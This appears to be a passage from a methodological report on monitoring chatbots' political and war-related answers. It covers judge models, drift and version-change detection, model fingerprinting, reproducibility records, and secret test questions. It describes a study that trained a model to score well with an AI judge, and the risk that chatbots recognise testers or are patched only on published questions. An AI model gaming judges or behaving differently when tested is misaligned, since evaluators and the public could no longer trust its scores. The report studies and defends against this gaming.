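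Doubao stayed close to official Chinese thinking. Qwen resembled ChatGPT in English, but its Chinese answers were closer to Beijing's views. It called Russia's concerns about NATO enlargement "not entirely valid" in English and "reasonable" in Chinese. ChatGPT gave arguments for both sides despite the instruction, then its own assessment. A model's national origin didn't always predict its answer. Llama condemned NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo as a breach of international law, in terms close to Doubao's, while Mistral defended it as legal.

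Ülgen describes these positions in words and assigns some models to schools of thought, such as liberal internationalism. This makes the differences easy to understand, but an observatory couldn't use such labels to detect a slight shift in a model's position between March and April. The instruction to be firm also makes it impossible to score balance fairly, because a model that follows it will give a one-sided answer.

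When the facts are disputed, scoring attribution works better than scoring accuracy. Doubao stated as fact that NATO had promised not to expand eastward and then broken its promise. Russia makes this claim and NATO disputes it, so coders can mark the missing attribution without deciding who is right. The statement that the United States should go to war with China if necessary to protect Taiwan is not a factual claim, but coders can still check whether the chatbot presents the main arguments and says who makes them.

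### Language models as judges

People can't grade 25,000 answers a week, so a large observatory will need a language model to score them, called a judge model. The judge should receive the question, the answer, the reference answer for that day and the coding instructions. Without the reference answer, a judge trained before January 2026 could mark a correct report of Maduro's capture as fabricated, repeating the mistake ChatGPT made on the morning of the raid.

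Judge models have known biases. They often prefer longer answers, can change their verdict when two answers swap places, and may favour writing from their own model family. Staff can reduce these biases by removing the chatbot's name, scoring each answer on its own, and running any comparison in both orders. Chupilkin found that models rate the same statements about Ukraine differently in different languages, so a judge may also apply a different standard to an answer in Russian than to one in Ukrainian.

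Phan and colleagues tested whether the choice of judge mattered. They report that several leading models, used as judges, ranked the tested systems in the same order but differed in how much asymmetry they counted as bias. The rankings therefore seem more reliable than the percentages. But models trained on much the same text may agree because they share the same blind spots. Only a comparison with human coders can show whether a judge applies the instructions as people would.

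Raw agreement is a poor test of this too. If 5% of answers contain a false claim, a judge that never finds one will agree with people 95% of the time. Staff need to know what share of the false answers the judge catches and how often it flags a sound one. They can then correct its results:

true rate = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

Suppose the judge flags 12% of English answers, catching 80% of the false ones and wrongly flagging 5% of the sound ones. About 9% of the English answers are then actually false. If the judge also flags 12% of Hindi answers and catches the same share of false ones, but wrongly flags 10% of the sound ones, only about 3% of the Hindi answers are false. Readers of the uncorrected figures would conclude that the chatbot was equally unreliable in both languages.

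The correction requires a large sample of human-checked answers in each language. If people check 400 answers and 5% are false, the judge's catch rate is estimated from only about 20 answers, with a standard error of about 9 percentage points. Pooling several months of checked answers would help, as long as the judge stayed the same.

#### Judging a company with its own model

GPT-5.5 judged the answers for Phan and colleagues' published scores and was also one of the models they ranked. It came second among the existing models with an average of 57.2%, just ahead of Mistral Medium 3.5 (57.0%), Gemini 3.1 Pro (56.6%) and DeepSeek V4 Pro (56.0%). Even a slight preference for its own answers could have decided second place. Such a preference is much less likely to have changed first place, because Grok 4.1 Fast led by ten points.

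An observatory could use judges from three different companies and measure any preference they show for their own company's chatbot. Suppose OpenAI's judge gives ChatGPT 80 points and the other chatbots 70 on average, while the remaining judges give them 74 and 68. OpenAI's judge scores competitors two points higher than the other judges do, but it scores ChatGPT six points higher, which suggests a four-point bonus for its own company. Excluding each judge from scoring its own company's chatbot would avoid the bonus, but chatbots would then have different sets of judges. It is better to have every judge score every answer and publish each judge's scores separately.

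Companies can also train their models to score well with an AI judge. Phan and colleagues did this deliberately, using about 1,000 prompts and Gemini as the judge. A small open model's rhetoric score rose from 20.9% to 61.5%, above every leading model they tested. GPT-5.5 did the final scoring, and the model also improved on other tests, so it hadn't only learned to produce answers that Gemini rates highly. Still, the result shows that a company could easily raise its score once it knew the scoring rules. This is another reason to keep some questions secret, and it also justifies having people check answers that the judge rates highly.

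### The objection that nobody is neutral

A more basic objection is that no organisation is neutral enough to say what happened in a war, and better coders and judges don't answer it. The reaction to the UN report on Minab illustrates the problem. Gulf News reported that a White House spokesperson accused the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, of "spouting unserious nonsense for decades". The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council over alleged bias. Washington would therefore see an observatory that relied on the mission as taking Iran's side, while Iran could accuse one that ignored the mission of taking Washington's.

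One response is to score whether a chatbot correctly reports who said what, instead of whether its verdict is right. Both governments can check that the mission reached its finding and that the State Department rejected it. Coders on either side should give a chatbot that reports both facts full marks for attribution, whatever they think of the mission.

But attribution alone can mislead. "Iran blames the United States and Israel, and President Trump says another country could have fired the missile" would have accurately described the two positions on 11 March, but it leaves out the video, the experts and the fact that no other country in the war is known to have the missile. If a panel rewarded such answers, companies would learn that quoting both governments is the safest response to any atrocity. The panel therefore has to keep a separate score for factual accuracy on claims that physical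 evidence can settle.

Dividing the dispute into smaller claims helps. Whether a US missile hit the school is a question of weapons and video evidence, which existed six months before the UN report. Whether the planners were reckless depends on what they knew, and whether the attack was a war crime is a legal judgement. Someone who distrusts the Human Rights Council can reject the war crime finding and still accept that a US missile hit the school. If the reference answer gives the evidence for each claim separately, a government can't discredit the whole answer by discrediting one source.

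Using coders from several countries is another safeguard. For Minab, the observatory might have Americans, Iranians and people from a country outside the war all grade the same answers. Nationality is only a rough guide to opinion, since an Iranian exile and an Iranian official may disagree more than either does with an American. Coders inside Iran could also face punishment for their grades, so they would need anonymity. Even so, if all three groups grade an answer as false, that grade is hard to dismiss as one country's prejudice.

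When groups of coders disagree about which chatbot is more balanced, the observatory should publish each group's scores and decline to rank the chatbots for balance. Suppose American coders give chatbot A 80 for balance and chatbot B 70, while Iranian coders give them 60 and 75. Averaging the scores would put B slightly ahead, 72.5 to 70, but would hide the fact that the two groups ranked the chatbots in opposite orders.

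## Telling a changed chatbot from a changed world

Suppose a chatbot's accuracy on questions about a war falls from 80 to 70 percent from one month to the next. The company may have changed the service, the war may have changed, or the chatbot's searches may now find worse pages. The observatory may also have caused the fall by rewording a question, collecting answers differently or switching to a new judge model. If the observatory blames the company without ruling out the other causes, it will eventually make a false accusation.

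### Pinned versions, moving names and apps

Programmers who use an API can often choose between two kinds of model name. A name with a date, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, refers to a fixed version. The plain name gpt-4o refers to whichever version OpenAI currently assigns to it. In their study of the 2024 US election, Cen and colleagues used plain names for OpenAI's and Google's models because they wanted the versions people were getting. They used dated names for Anthropic's models because its API offered no plain ones. Around 2 October 2024, OpenAI switched the name gpt-4o from its May version to its August version, and the answers changed immediately.

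The model name shown in a consumer app doesn't reliably identify what produced an answer. An app may display "Claude Sonnet 5", but the user can't choose a dated version of it or see when the company edits the system prompt.

An observatory can still use a pinned version of the model for comparison by asking it the same questions through the API, with web search off, on the days it questions the app. The pinned version has no access to news or new web pages. If its answers stay the same while the app's change, the cause is probably something only the app has, such as a newer model, a new filter or different search results. The observatory has to compare the answers themselves rather than their scores, because the pinned version's score on a continuing war will fall as the reference answers are updated, even if its own answers don't change.

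A provider that pins a model version promises not to change it, but outsiders can't inspect the model to check. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) therefore treats its results from pinned API models as descriptive.

### Questions that events should not affect

Cen and colleagues built their study around the difference between a changed model and a changed world. Over about four months, their 12 models gave more than 16 million responses, according to MIT CSAIL's *Peering inside political AI*. The questions came from three groups:

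- 158 election questions whose answers campaign events should not affect, such as the date of the election or a candidate's voting record before 2024.
- 415 election questions whose answers events could affect, such as which controversies surround a candidate.
- 32 control questions from standard tests of mathematics, medicine and general knowledge.

The researchers repeated the election questions in 22 forms, including one that began with "I am a Democrat". Eight of the models had no internet access, so the news could not have caused changes in their answers.

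The researchers compared thousands of free-text answers by using software to turn each one into a list of 384 numbers representing its meaning. They measured how far each day's answer was from that model's average answer to the same question. A sudden, lasting shift in this distance, which they call a step, suggests something about the system has changed.

They found step changes on 3 September, 24 September and 2 October, along with smaller irregular movements. OpenAI's switch explains the October change. The September changes have no known explanation, and they appeared even in models without internet access. The changes were often slight. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet typically declined to predict the vote by saying that this wasn't possible, but from 3 September it declined with an apology. An observatory's scores wouldn't reflect such a difference, so a detectable change may not matter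 to users.

The step on 3 September affected several Claude and GPT models at once, so its cause may lie in the study itself. Two rival companies are less likely to have changed several models on the same day than the researchers are to have changed their collection software. The researchers switched to a different version of Perplexity's model that day, so they may have been editing the software then. This evidence is circumstantial, and Google's model showed no step.

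In another case, the researchers suspect that their own method caused the shift. In mid-October, a version of GPT-4o with web search began answering both kinds of election question differently. More of its answers were hitting the 128-token limit that the team had set to save money, and many were cut off before the main point.

On 24 September, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answers changed on questions that events could affect, but not on the control questions. The model had a date in its name and no internet access, so the change is hard to explain as a response to the news, although it looks like one. A company can change how its chatbot handles current politics without affecting its answers about algebra or the date of an election. An observatory therefore needs control questions close to its subject, such as who shot down flight MH17, as well as unrelated ones.

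The pattern across questions and chatbots then suggests where to look first:

| What changes | Most likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| One chatbot, on all questions including controls | The service | Whether the pinned version also changed |
| One chatbot, on one subject | The service's handling of that subject, or its search results | The sources it cites, and its answers with search off |
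| All chatbots that search the web, on current events only | The event or its coverage | The pages they have started citing |
| All chatbots, on all questions | The observatory's method | A frozen model that the observatory runs itself |
| The scores, but not the answers | The judge model or the reference answers | The new judge's scores for old answers |

These are only starting points, because two causes can coincide. A company may release a new model in the week a ceasefire collapses.

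### A month of daily answers from the apps

Vasilyev (2026), in *Robustness of Chatbot LLM Judgments of Presidential Actions and Hypothetical Reforms*, looked for such changes in consumer apps. From 13 September to 12 October 2026, Vasilyev gave five chatbot configurations the same two sets of items twice a day, each time in a new temporary chat. The five were Mistral's chatbot, Gemini Flash 3.6, Claude Sonnet 5, and Claude Opus 5 at two effort settings.

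The chatbots scored 40 actions by US presidents, including arming Ukraine and capturing Maduro, from −5 to +5 for their long-term effect on the country. They also scored 15 hypothetical reforms from 1 to 5. For each item, they gave a short comment and a confidence rating. They made 16,500 judgments over the month.

Vasilyev measured drift by comparing answers given d days apart:

drift(d) = average of |score on day t + d − score on day t|

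The average covers all items, all pairs of days d days apart, and every pairing of the daily runs. For d = 0, it compares the two runs from the same day, which received identical prompts, so it measures chance variation. Suppose a chatbot rates an action +3 twice on Monday, then +2 and +1 on Tuesday. The same-day differences are 0 and 1, which average 0.5, while the four differences between Monday and Tuesday average 1.5, leaving 1 point to explain.

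On the presidential actions, two runs on the same day differed by 0.27 to 0.39 points for Gemini and the Claude configurations and by 0.55 for Mistral. Runs on consecutive days differed by 0.08 to 0.20 points more. Vasilyev attributes this increase mainly to the order of the items, which changed every day but was the same for both runs on a given day. One more day of news could hardly have changed judgments of actions taken months or years earlier. But the design can't fully separate the effect of the new order from the effect of a day passing. Shuffling the items before every run would have done so.

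Over the following 24 days, drift on the actions grew by only another 0.06 to 0.14 points, except for Mistral. Reordering a list therefore seems to have changed the scores about as much as several weeks of drift did. An observatory can avoid this by asking each question in a separate conversation.

A drift curve can also make a sudden change look gradual. Mistral's drift rose steadily from 0.67 to about 1.0 as the interval between compared days grew, but most of the rise came from a single change after day 14. Longer intervals are more likely to span that change. Only 3% of pairs of consecutive days do, compared with 50% of pairs ten days apart and 93% of pairs 15 days apart. Plotting the daily averages shows the sudden change directly.

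#### Three changes with little or no trace

Vasilyev found three changes in the services during the month. On 27 September, Mistral's app renamed its "incognito" mode "Temporary chat", and a day later the separate "Think" option disappeared. According to Mistral's release notes, it was moving users to a new interface in phases, but its documentation doesn't name the model behind the new version. Users would have seen little more than a renamed option, but from that day the comments on the actions were almost three times as long, the average size of the scores fell from 3.2 to 2.5, and confidence fell from 4.1 to 2.9 on a five-point scale.

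The change in Claude Sonnet 5 was harder to see. Vasilyev asked it every day for its knowledge cutoff, and it usually answered January 2026. On six days between 18 and 24 September, it answered August 2026. On those days its comments were also about 16% longer, and it rated the reforms as less contested. Chatbots often misstate their own cutoff, so the answer alone doesn't show which model was running. But the three changes coincided, which suggests that Anthropic was serving a different model or configuration under the same name.

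Claude Opus 5 changed without any such clue. On five of the seven days from 15 to 21 September, it was markedly more neutral. At the higher effort setting, it gave 14.3% of the actions a score of zero, compared with 2.5% on the other days before 22 September. Its comments stayed the same length, and it reported the same cutoff. The episode ended on 22 September, the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's published system prompt for Opus 5 didn't change during the month. A weekly round held on 17 September would have missed the episode, because that was one of the two normal days.

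#### The permutation test

Vasilyev used a permutation test to check whether such differences could be due to chance. Sonnet's comments averaged 82.5 characters on the six unusual days and 71.0 on 23 others. Vasilyev left out one day on which Sonnet gave both cutoffs. If the dates made no difference, any six days might show a gap that large. The test calculates the gap for all 475,020 ways of choosing six days out of 29. Fewer than one choice in 10,000 gave a gap as large as the real one.

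That probability is likely too low, because the test treats the days as interchangeable. Each of the six unusual days fell next to at least one other unusual day, and neighbouring days may resemble each other for ordinary reasons. A stricter test would slide the pattern of six days along the calendar. The pattern has only 29 possible positions, so the probability could never fall below 1 in 29, or 3.4%. Stronger evidence comes from 22 September, in the middle of the episode, when Sonnet again reported January and its comments returned to their usual length. Both changed back the next day.

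The Opus episode required more care because Vasilyev had seen the results before picking out the five days. Testing those days against the rest would almost guarantee a significant difference. Vasilyev instead compared all nine days before the release of Opus 5.5, four of them normal, with all the days from then on. Eleven of the 12 measures still differed at the 5% level.

### Slower change

A month is too short to show gradual trends. *Changing Tunes* (Nogueira, Große Perdekamp and colleagues, 2026) followed models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for 36 weeks, asking 200 questions on 12 political topics each week. The answers mostly stayed neutral but moved slightly to the right and became more hedged. The shifts often coincided with new versions, which suggests that changes to the models were one cause. But the researchers derived the questions from real changes in regulation, so the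 policy debates may also have changed over that period.

The best-known early study of this kind, by Chen, Zaharia and Zou in 2023, found substantial differences between the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were openly released as different versions. The 2023 study therefore showed that an update can greatly change a model's behaviour, but not that companies make such changes unannounced.

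### Fingerprinting a model

Control questions can miss a small change to a model. Fingerprinting methods test for changes in the probabilities the model assigns to words, and their prompts don't have to be about politics.

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues sent the single letter "x" to 189 model services every hour for more than four months, asking for one token in reply and the probabilities of the most likely tokens. These probabilities fluctuate a little even when nothing has changed, partly because servers process many users' requests together, so the researchers reported a change only when the shift was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run. They found none in the 19 services that OpenAI ran itself. Hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices would cost about 14 cents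 a year, but only 23% of the services on the marketplace OpenRouter supplied the probabilities.

A later method needs only the text of the answers. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, search for prompts on which two tokens are almost tied as the most likely to begin the answer. They set the temperature to zero, so the model normally gives the same first token every time. On these prompts, tiny calculation errors make it alternate between the two tied tokens. Even slight retraining tends to break the tie, and one of the tokens then disappears from the answers. The team checked 53 services daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. The hosting company Together AI confirmed one in its public changelog, which reported that it had redirected requests for one Mistral model to a larger one.

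The newest method, *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, tests whether a host really serves the open-weight model it advertises. The tester needs a copy of the model and follows three steps:

1. Send the service 200 prompts and use the copy to calculate how surprising each reply would be if that model had written it.
2. Adjust the calculation for an overall shift, since honest hosts use different temperatures and system prompts.
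3. Count the replies that are still very surprising, and raise an alarm if there are more of them than honest settings would produce.

In tests on 26 apparently honest services, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. When a cheaper model answered 10% of requests, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. It almost always failed in one setting, where the developer itself served the previous version of the same model as the substitute. Each test costs less than 16 cents in API fees.

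None of these methods works on a closed consumer app. ChatGPT's app doesn't let users set the temperature or see token probabilities, and nobody outside OpenAI has a copy of the model. An observatory can use the first two methods to monitor pinned versions on the API. For the apps, it has to rely on control questions and simple features such as answer length.

### A frozen model as a check on the method

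An observatory can test its own work with a model that no company can change. It downloads an open-weight model, stores the files and the software that runs them, and asks this model the full panel of questions in every round. It translates and scores the answers the same way as the other models' answers. If the frozen model's scores on the control questions jump in May, the observatory changed something in its own process that month.

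The observatory should run the model on its own computers. Most of the changes that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suspected were in open-weight models on rented services, and *API-TAIL* found that honest hosts run the same model with different settings. Answers from a rented copy could therefore change for the same reasons as answers from ChatGPT.

A second copy of the same frozen model, this one with live web search, would help separate changes in the web from changes in the service. It would read whatever pages the search finds that day. If Russian outlets publish hundreds of articles about an invented massacre and both this copy and Gemini begin repeating the claim, the new articles are a more likely cause than a change at Google. If Gemini changes and the copy doesn't, the result is harder to interpret, because Google's search may rank the pages differently. Saving the search results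 and giving the same pages to the copy later would show whether the pages alone produce the error.

The frozen model doesn't run through the consumer apps, so it can't reveal faults in the software that collects answers from them. To catch those faults, staff still need to type some questions by hand, as described earlier. Newer chatbots will also become better than the frozen model at writing and following instructions, but this doesn't matter because the check compares the model only with its own past answers.

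### When the judge changes

Replacing the judge model can change a chatbot's scores even if every answer stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared successive judges on fixed sets of answers and found that newer or larger ones were not reliably better. Zhang and Yang examined what changes when a new judge takes over. They had old and new versions of the same models score research proposals, and found three kinds of change that call for different responses:

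- The new judge is stricter or more lenient overall. GPT-5.5 scored the same 48 proposals 0.45 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4 did. An adjustment can correct the average.
- The new judge ranks the answers differently. No adjustment can repair this, so the new judge has to score the old answers too.
- The new judge stops distinguishing good answers from bad. One Mistral update gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although its written comments still differed sensibly. Such a judge is unusable.

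Zhang and Yang suggest testing a new judge with about 200 calls before switching to it. The proposals in their study are very unlike chatbot answers about a war, so the sizes of these shifts won't carry over. But an observatory could run the same test on its own saved answers.

Suppose the old judge gave a chatbot's answers 70 points in May, and a new judge gives its June answers 64. If the new judge gives the saved May answers 65, five points of the fall come from the change of judge and one from the chatbot. When rescoring the May answers, the new judge must use the reference answers from May, or it will penalise the chatbot for omitting later events.

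Rescoring is fairly cheap. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, paid about 0.16 cents for each call to a strong judge. At that price, rescoring a year's 1.3 million answers from the weekly observatory described earlier would cost about $2,000. Longer answers and reference answers would raise the cost, but the observatory could limit it by rescoring a random sample.

The company behind the judge may also change it without notice. To detect this, Li has the current judge repeatedly rescore a fixed set of answers that people have already graded, so only a change in the judge can shift the scores. Li tested this by replacing one Gemini judge with another that was slightly more lenient, by at most 0.07 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one dataset, the method detected the switch in all 60 simulated runs when it used 200 graded answers, but in only four when it used 50 and rescored them less often.

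A judge may change in one language but not in others, so an observatory would need a graded set for each language. Grading ten sets of 200 answers would take one person about 100 hours at three minutes an answer.

Even a judge that never changes can become less accurate. *PromptOps* (2026) describes how a fixed judge's grades can stop matching people's because the answers it grades have changed. A judge that grades answers about air strikes well may do badly when a naval blockade becomes the main news. The fixed set can't reveal this, so staff also need to grade some new answers in every round.

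### Three hundred tests a week

An observatory that runs many tests for change will find many changes that aren't real. With five chatbots, ten languages and the six scores proposed earlier, it would run 300 tests a week. At the usual 5% significance level, these would produce about 15 false alarms a week (300 × 0.05), or nearly 800 a year, even if nothing had changed. Publishing every alarm would soon make the observatory's reports unreliable.

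The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% level by the number of tests. Each test then has to be significant at about the 0.017% level, which keeps the chance of even one false alarm in a week below 5%. But this makes the tests less sensitive. In the weekly observatory described earlier, one chatbot's accuracy in one language would have to change by about 10 points, rather than about 5, to count as significant.

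A less strict method, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, limits the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. It ranks the 300 probabilities from smallest to largest and compares the first with 5%/300, the second with 2 × 5%/300, and so on. The observatory finds the last probability that is below its limit, then reports that result and all those ranked before it. Zhang and Yang used this correction, and one of their three shifts, with an original probability of about 4.5%, was no longer statistically significant.

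Repeating a test is often better than making it stricter. After an alarm, staff can ask the affected questions again the next day and compare the new answers with a long earlier baseline. Of 15 false alarms, only about one would recur by chance. But an alarm that doesn't recur may still have been real, since Sonnet's answers returned to normal for one day in the middle of its episode. Staff should therefore repeat the questions for several days before dismissing a large change.

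Checking the same series repeatedly also causes false alarms. Li tested the common practice of having software check for a change after every new observation, at the 5% significance level each time. It raised a false alarm in 75% of simulated series in which nothing had changed.

Li's alternative works like repeated betting. The software starts with a stake of 1 and keeps betting, at fair odds, that something has changed. If nothing has, the stake has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however long the series runs, so an alarm set at 20 has at most a 5% chance of ever going off falsely. With 300 series, the threshold would have to be 6,000 to keep the chance of any false alarm at or below 5%.

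### The provider's reason

Confirming that a service changed doesn't establish why it changed or whether anyone at the company intended it. In three incidents in 2025, an altered system prompt shaped the answers Grok gave users on X. Its developer, xAI, blamed rogue employees for two of them and a faulty update for the third. The same year, infrastructure bugs at Anthropic degraded Claude's answers for weeks, affecting 16% of requests to one model at the peak. Sabotage, a bad update and a server fault could all look from outside like a sudden change in the answers.

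Timing alone doesn't establish the cause of a change. The Opus 5 episode ended on the day Anthropic released Opus 5.5, but Vasilyev found no evidence that the company was testing the new model or had moved computing power to it, and reports the cause as unknown. Coincidences are to be expected on political subjects, because a speech, a lawsuit or a government complaint will nearly always fall in the same week as a change.

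Asking the company may not help. When Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues contacted providers about suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI didn't reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI said they couldn't share details. An observatory should still send its findings to the company before publishing and print any reply, but it can't verify an explanation without internal records. If a chatbot's refusals about Crimea rose from 5% to 30% on 12 May while its answers to the control questions stayed the same, the observatory could responsibly report that change, but it would need evidence from inside the company to report that the company was censoring the subject.

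## What must be recorded and published

If an observatory reports that a chatbot's refusals to answer questions about Crimea rose sharply on 12 May, the company may deny it. Nobody can settle the dispute by questioning the chatbot again, because the service that ran on 11 May no longer exists, so critics can check only what the observatory saved.

### Redoing the analysis and getting the same answers

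"Reproducible" can mean that another team gets the same scores from the stored answers, or that it gets the same answers when it asks the same chatbot the same questions. An observatory can promise reproducible scores, but usually not reproducible answers.

In *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, Sarkar (2026) describes a study for which only the analysis can still be repeated. In May and June 2026, Sarkar asked open models on a commercial service to identify the structure of various prompts, and ranked eight of them by how consistently they answered. On 15 July the service withdrew four of the eight. People can still download open models, but they can't query the service as it ran that June. Others can redo much of the analysis because Sarkar saved 293 raw outputs. Sarkar writes that nobody could have checked half the paper from the summary tables alone. One model is missing from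 part of the analysis because Sarkar tested it before turning on the setting that saved its outputs.

Pinned versions are less dependable than their dated names suggest. In September 2025, Facchini (2026), in *Auditing a Moving Target*, had four models decide whether to invest in startups whose founders differed only in name and university. A year later, the providers had retired two of the models, and a third was no longer available through the channel Facchini had used. The fourth, a dated version of GPT-4.1, was still available, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. The preference remained near this lower level five weeks later, which makes chance a less likely explanation for the drop. In their documentation, the providers promised between zero and six months' notice of changes, but they missed their own deadlines in both cases that Facchini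 could check.

Research on a retired model "expires along with" it, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance* (2025) started from 69 software engineering articles that used OpenAI's services and could partly reproduce only two. Many of the problems were unrelated to model retirement, such as missing files, incomplete documentation and faulty code, and an observatory can avoid them.

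### What to save with each answer

| Item | What to save | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Exact text, language and any earlier messages | A new wording looks like a new answer |
| Answer | Full text and a screenshot | Nobody can score it again |
| Time | When each answer arrived | Staff may use the wrong reference answer |
| User | Country of the internet address, account type, memory, any script | Another team can't repeat the test |
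| Service | Displayed model name, search setting, visible changes to the page | An update passes unnoticed |
| Sources | Every link, with a copy of the page | The page changes or disappears |
| Score | Each scorer's mark, the judge's version, the reference answer used | A new judge looks like a new chatbot |
| Method | Version of the collection and scoring software | The observatory's own changes look like the company's |
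| Failures | Errors, time-outs and repeated attempts | Refusals vanish from the data |

AI Watchman illustrates two of these problems. Dai and colleagues date each answer by the day its batch finished, and a round takes about ten days. These limits matter little when the task is to repeat a Wikipedia article, but they would make the data useless for questions about a raid that happened that week.

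The project also changed its method on 15 August 2025. In GPT-4.1's first run, 103 of the 166 refusals were due to the length of the text. Since the change, the software has shortened such texts to 19,000 characters and tried again. A reader who didn't know this could mistake a fall in refusals for a change of policy at OpenAI.

Failed attempts need their own entries. When a chatbot refused to score items or broke the required format, Vasilyev repeated the run in a new chat. The dataset therefore has all 16,500 planned judgments but doesn't record how often the chatbots refused. This was reasonable for a study of how stable the judgments were, but an observatory that did the same would lose one of its main results, the refusal rate.

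The model version is the hardest item to record. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) recommends that journals require the model's full dated name. Facchini wants providers to send a version record with every response. Consumer apps supply no such record, so an observatory has to collect indirect clues. For example, it can ask each chatbot for its knowledge cutoff every day, as Vasilyev did with the Claude models.

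Staff should also save a copy of each cited page on the day of the answer. They can't rely on the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's collection of saved web pages, because some sites block it. Fortune (2026) reported that 241 sites do, including those of 23 news organisations, such as The New York Times.

### What projects release now

Academic projects already publish a lot. Cen and colleagues released their questions and the models' responses, so other teams can test their own explanations for the changes of September 2024, which remain unexplained. But they cut some answers short, and nobody can recover the missing text.

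AI Watchman publishes its code and texts. On its website, readers can click on a subject to see each response with the model, the date and the revision of the Wikipedia page. The paper lists the phrases that the software counts as refusals, so a reader who disagrees with one can remove it and count again. Vasilyev published the prompts word for word, along with the date, score, confidence and comment for every judgment.

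Commercial monitors have more reason to withhold material. NewsGuard did not publish its full list of Pravda prompts. Its monthly percentages also don't show how often several chatbots failed on the same claim, so the significance test described earlier used an assumed correlation. A file of individual answers, with the claims replaced by code numbers, would let readers calculate the actual correlation without revealing the prompts.

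### What companies can do with the questions

Publishing the questions lets others check them, but it also lets a company train its next model on them, or patch the failures one at a time by adding a line to the system prompt or a rule to a filter. The score then rises, but the chatbot may be no better on similar questions that the observatory never asked.

In 2024, researchers at Scale AI wrote more than a thousand new problems to match GSM8K, a public set of school arithmetic problems. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new problems, which suggests they had partly learned the old ones. The leading models showed little difference. Cen and colleagues took eight of their 32 control questions from GSM8K, so even a control question can become easier for a model that has seen it before.

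A company might also recognise the tester. In 2015, US regulators announced that Volkswagen had fitted diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and turned the pollution controls fully on only during those tests. University researchers had found the higher emissions by measuring them on ordinary roads. The American magazine Consumer Reports buys its test products anonymously from shops so that manufacturers can't send it specially chosen samples.

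A chatbot company can easily recognise an observatory that sends the same sentences every week from the same accounts and internet addresses. Once or twice a year, the observatory could send part of the panel through accounts and addresses it has never used before. The new accounts should match the regular ones in country, language and subscription. If the regular accounts get clearly better answers on the same day, the company may be treating them differently.

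There are three main ways to handle the questions:

| Policy | What outsiders can check | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Publish everything at once | Questions, answers and scores | Companies can prepare for every later round |
| Publish after a delay | The same, but months later | Nobody can check a disputed finding while it is news |
| Keep a share secret | Most of the panel now, the rest after retirement | Readers must trust the staff about the secret share |

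*Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (MINT Research, 2026) gives a precedent for keeping some questions secret. AILuminate, a test run by the industry consortium MLCommons, has reserve sets of prompts that its operators can rotate. The report also quotes Google DeepMind staff on a confidential form of testing in which "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". An observatory that uses consumer apps can't have that protection, because every question reaches the company's servers in readable form. It can keep questions secret from the public and from other companies, but the company under test could find them in its logs, so staff should replace them regularly.

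A mixture of public and secret questions seems best. The observatory can publish most core questions from the start, because people will want to check their trend lines. It can release questions about breaking news within days, since they soon go out of date anyway. It could keep a fifth of the core questions secret for a year, then publish them with all their answers.

### Using matched pairs to detect patching

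Secret questions can also show whether publication has distorted the scores. Staff write questions in pairs that match in subject, difficulty and amount of reliable coverage. They ask all of them for a month, then toss a coin for each pair to decide which question to publish. A month after publication, they calculate:

publication effect = (change in public score) − (change in secret score)

Suppose a chatbot gets 70% right on both sets at first. After publication it gets 88% on the public questions and 74% on the secret ones. The four-point rise on the secret questions suggests a general improvement, and the other 14 points of the rise on the public questions are the publication effect.

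With 20 pairs and 20 repeats a month, and the same variance assumptions as before, the standard error is about 4 points, so a 14-point effect is unlikely to be chance. The true error will be larger if updates help some questions much more than others. Because the public question in each pair was chosen by coin flip, staff can allow for this by randomly swapping the labels within pairs thousands of times and counting how often a gap at least as large appears.

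A large effect still doesn't prove that the company patched anything. Journalists may have written about the published questions, and the chatbot may now find their articles. Staff can check for this with the frozen model that has live web search.

Staff can also ask reworded versions of the public questions. If the chatbot answers only the published wording correctly, the fix is very narrow. If it now rejects the false claim however people phrase it, users have benefited and the company deserves credit. But the public score no longer indicates how the chatbot handles other false claims, so the observatory should use the secret questions to measure that.

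Readers need some assurance that staff didn't rewrite the secret questions after seeing the answers. Before the first round, the observatory can put the questions and reference answers in one file and publish the file's cryptographic hash, a short code that software calculates from the contents. Changing a single letter would produce a different code, and nobody can work backwards from the code to the questions. When the observatory publishes the file a year later, anyone can check that it matches the code.

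### Registering the method and correcting mistakes

Small decisions in the analysis can change the results. Sarkar measured some prompts more than once and had to choose which measurement to count. One rule counted the runs with the larger time budget, and another counted the earliest runs. Both were reasonable, but switching between them changed the results of four of the eight models and moved the share of perfectly consistent cases from 27.6% to 20.5%. Sarkar had at first applied one of the rules without recording it.

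An observatory should therefore register its rules before each round, including how it chooses questions, handles repeated attempts and decides whether a change is significant. Facchini wrote a plan before collecting data for the last of three studies, but kept it as a dated document and didn't register it publicly, so outsiders have to trust the date. Facchini amended the plan once after the data came in, then deposited the plan, the amendment and a comparison with the published analysis. An observatory could file the same documents in a public registry that dates them itself. It should still be able to change its rules, since wars produce situations that no plan foresees, but readers should be able to see which decisions came after the results.

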